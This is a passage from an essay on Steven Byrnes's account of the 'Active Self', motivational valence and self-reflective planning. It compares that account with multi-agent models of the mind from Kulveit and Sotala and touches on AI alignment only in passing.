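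One could object to Byrnes, as to Metzinger's claim that selves do not exist, that a bad description can still describe something. If the brain contains a planning process, "Active Self" may be an inaccurate name for it. To answer this objection, Byrnes needs cases in which the planning process and the supposed Active Self differ, and his theory of motivation provides some.

### Motivating thoughts

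*Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), the last post in the series, sets out Byrnes's alternative account of how people come to do things. Its central term is valence, meaning how motivating or demotivating a thought is. The brain keeps thoughts with positive valence and drops those with negative valence. If the idea of going to the beach occurs to a man and has positive valence, ideas about how to get there will follow. One of them may remind him of the traffic, and if that thought has negative valence, he will probably stay at home.

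Byrnes also distinguishes self-reflective thoughts from others. A student doing algebra might think "now solve for x", which is about the equation, or "here I am, solving for x", which is about herself. He writes S(X) for the self-reflective version of a thought X. The two versions can have different valences. The table gives some of his examples.

| Thought of the act | Thought of oneself doing it | Example | What tends to happen |
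|---|---|---|---|
| Motivating | Motivating | Going inside, for someone who wants to be indoors | The person makes a plan, carries it out and says "I wanted to" |
| Motivating | Demotivating | Smoking, for someone who is trying to quit | Any planning is quick and simple, and the person blames an urge |
| Demotivating | Motivating | Stepping into an ice-cold shower | The person intends to do it but may not manage to |

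People usually think of the Active Self as wanting whatever they feel motivated to see themselves doing. Like Metzinger, Byrnes compares observing a want to checking a refrigerator light, because opening the door to look changes the light. To observe yourself wanting something, you have to think about yourself wanting it. If that thought is demotivating, the wanting stops as soon as you try to observe it. So the wants people can observe steadily are mostly ones they approve of.

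### The cigarette at the bottom of the bag

In Byrnes's main example, a man is trying to quit smoking, and there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. The idea of smoking occurs to him, and it has positive valence. He thinks of emptying the bag, taking the cigarette and putting everything else back. The plan seems appealing, and he carries it out without ever thinking of himself as someone who is smoking again.

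Afterwards the man may say that he did it without thinking, and he would not say that he had exercised his free will. But he could not have emptied and repacked a bag in the right order by accident, and he had to foresee that the cigarette would be within reach once the other things were out. Byrnes suggests that he acted "unreflectively". He had a goal and found a series of steps that led to it, without the kind of thought that people attribute to the Active Self.

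This helps answer the objection that "Active Self" is just an inaccurate name for the planner, because the example includes planning that the man would not attribute to his Active Self. In Byrnes's second example, someone lying in bed needs to catch a train. The thought of getting up sets off planning, such as promising themselves a coffee at the station, but so does the thought of the soft pillow, which leads them to look for reasons why five more minutes would do no harm. People can switch between planning for two opposite goals. Yet this person will say that they want to get up and that the pillow is stopping them. They count only one of the two goals as their own, although their planning serves both.

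If Byrnes is right, people's self-models misrepresent which planning is theirs. This doesn't settle claim B, because one planning process might switch between the train and the pillow, or each might have its own. His description fits a single process more naturally, since he gives one general rule that any motivating thought leads to planning. But he doesn't argue that there is only one planner, and he says that several types of learning algorithm shape which thoughts occur to people and how motivating they are.

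The cigarette example is a plausible anecdote but also limited evidence, since people may well have a brief self-reflective thought and forget it. *The Active Self* concedes that the example clearly involved wanting, and that people may fit such episodes into their usual picture by saying "I wasn't myself for a moment".

### What self-reflective thoughts add

Byrnes thinks that planning without self-reflection has to stay fairly simple. Elaborate plans usually depend on how the planner will think and feel later, so making them involves thinking about oneself. The smoker might realise that his promise to quit will hold him back, and that if he drives to his friend Jo's house, the smell of smoke will help him break it. But this plan makes him picture himself breaking his promise, which is demotivating, so he will probably abandon the plan and perhaps the idea of smoking as well.

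Someone who is happy to see herself reaching a goal has no such difficulty. She can make deals with herself, avoid temptations and deliberately keep her mind on the goal. Byrnes explains willpower as the simplest of these methods. The man in bed keeps his attention on the thought "I am getting up" so that he doesn't think of the pillow.

This often fails, and Byrnes suggests that people have an innate dislike of controlling their attention. Random thoughts are sometimes useful, so blocking them has a drawback. Suppose the thought of getting up has a valence of +3, and the man needs four units of attention to keep the pillow out of his mind. If each unit subtracts 0.5, the total valence is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = +1, and he gets up. After a bad night each unit might subtract 1. The total is then −1, so he stops trying and stays in bed. The numbers are only an illustration, and Byrnes knows of no experiment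 that has looked for such a penalty signal in the brain.

In his account, the self-model is useful for planning, as the map is for Ismael's ship. A planner with a good model of its own future moods has more options than one without. The account also explains how people can plan skilfully without feeling like agents, as Martin's meditators reported. They could still know how they tend to think and feel, and lose only the belief in an inner cause behind those thoughts and feelings.

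But some shameful plans are long and elaborate. A gambler may spend years opening secret accounts, intercepting letters from the bank and inventing reasons for being late, and hate himself throughout. Byrnes allows that someone who skilfully rationalises staying in bed may, at that moment, be happy to see himself staying there. He could say the same about the gambler. But if good planning is the only evidence that a self-reflective thought was motivating, the theory can explain any case. To test it, psychologists would need a separate measure of motivation. They could ask people at random moments how they felt about seeing themselves pursue a goal, and later compare the answers with the plans those people made.

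### Can such a search be goal-neutral?

A search that depends on valence can be retargetable without being goal-neutral. Almost any thought can become motivating, so people can plan for almost any goal. But valence comes partly from hunger, pain and the desire to be liked, and Byrnes describes three ways these could affect the search.

They affect which goals get any planning. An accountant may understand that her tax return is due and still plan nothing if the thought of it has no positive valence. They also affect which options get compared. The manager whose directors asked for savings might briefly think of closing her own department, find the thought painful and drop it before comparing it with anything else. Finally, they affect which methods are available, because someone who is ashamed of a goal cannot comfortably use plans that involve thinking about herself pursuing it.

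A defender of claim C could answer that these wants are part of the goal. The man who stays away from the beach because of traffic was looking for a pleasant afternoon, which two hours in a hot car would spoil, so his search was not biased. This seems right in his case, but the manager's case is different because her directors gave her a goal that did not include protecting her job. If everything she wants counts as part of her goal, then no search could be biased by other wants, and claim C would be true by definition. The claim is interesting only if the goal can be specified separately from those other wants.

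An engineer can give the General Problem Solver a new goal and leave the rest of the program unchanged, but that may be hard to do with people. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that people's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is difficult to draw a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them. A friend who persuades a doctor to leave medicine may give her a new goal, but he may also change how attractive her colleagues, salary and past choices seem to her. The search would then be working with a different goal and different valences at once, which makes it difficult to find out whether it treats all goals alike.

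Some of these biases may be useful. A person who gave equal attention to every goal anyone suggested would never finish anything, and one who could not drop unpleasant ideas might spend all day on them.

### Readers who could not find it

Some readers of *The Active Self* said that it did not match their own experience. One, who found it strange to read, had a mostly unified self but nothing like the inner operator Byrnes described, and had assumed such language was just a metaphor. Another looked for the Active Self in the moment between ranking the options and acting on the best one, and usually found nothing there. This reader felt they were deciding when they made a spreadsheet and discussed it with friends, but not when they chose which question to ask someone, because then the action followed directly from the ranking.

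Byrnes originally called the concept "the homunculus", or little person. A third reader objected that this made the idea sound ridiculous, and that denying the homunculus came close to denying that people exist. In January 2026 Byrnes replaced the term throughout the series, writing that he had failed to appreciate how much people's ideas of themselves differ. He had also borrowed "homunculus" from Dennett, who used it for an inner spectator, whereas Byrnes meant an inner cause of actions. He had already deleted a paragraph describing how, in his own mind, the body felt like something the homunculus operates.

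These readers make it less likely that nearly everyone has the concept. They also give some support to Byrnes's more important claim that people do not need it. If someone who works, argues and plans as well as anyone else really has no idea of an inner decider, reasoning cannot depend on having that idea. But the evidence is a handful of comments on a specialist website, and Byrnes suspects that everyone who has the idea of willpower must also have some idea of what exerts it. The disagreement may be partly about how literally people take their own words.

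Another reader questioned where the concept comes from, since a feeling that something is unpredictable does not obviously explain why it seems alive. The reader suggested that people may instead understand animals through a ready-made template for minds, perhaps based on their own. Byrnes replied that people readily see a cockroach as alive and as trying to hide, but are surprised to learn that it remembers anything, which suggests to him that wanting comes first and the rest of a mind is optional. His examples show that unpredictability alone is not enough to explain why something seems alive. The clicks of a Geiger counter are unpredictable but seem lifeless, while Homer Simpson seems alive even in an episode you know by heart. Byrnes says that bodily arousal also matters, but how the two combine remains unclear. Even if he is wrong about this, he could still be right that the Active Self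 is a learned concept.

### A mind of many agents

Other writers in the same circles think the feeling of inner conflict reveals something real. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), Jan Kulveit combined the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs with the idea that a mind consists of several interacting agents. He asked whose goals an AI system should serve if one person contains several parts that want different things.

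Kaj Sotala developed a related view in a series of posts that began in 2019. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* draws on a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a group of parts. Sotala imagines a robot that has to avoid catastrophes. Some of its parts learn to recognise the signs of past dangers and steer it away from them, while others take over when a danger seems close. On this view, a man whose classmates once laughed at him may have a part that still tries to protect him by keeping him silent in meetings, even though he wants a promotion and knows that silence will not get him one.

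Sotala's parts are more like Minsky's agencies than like the identities of dissociative identity disorder, because the person need not experience them as separate people. Unlike anything in Byrnes's account, each part can have its own beliefs and strategies. Byrnes would say that for this man the thought of speaking has negative valence and the thought of promotion has positive valence. Sotala would add that one part of him expects laughter and another does not.

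The two accounts differ on what should change the man's behaviour. If a single planner uses everything he knows, reminding him that his colleagues are kind should make speaking less frightening straight away. If the silent part has its own beliefs, he may sincerely agree that they are kind and stay just as quiet until something changes that part's expectations. People often behave in the second way. But habits are also slow to change, and a fear can outlast the belief that produced it, so this behaviour does not show that the fear belongs to something with its own goals.

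Subagents also need not have separate searches. Several sources of motivation could take turns using one planner, and anyone who saw only the resulting behavior might think there were several planners. The man might use the same skill at imagining his colleagues' reactions both when ambition leads him to prepare a speech and when fear leads him to look for reasons not to give one.
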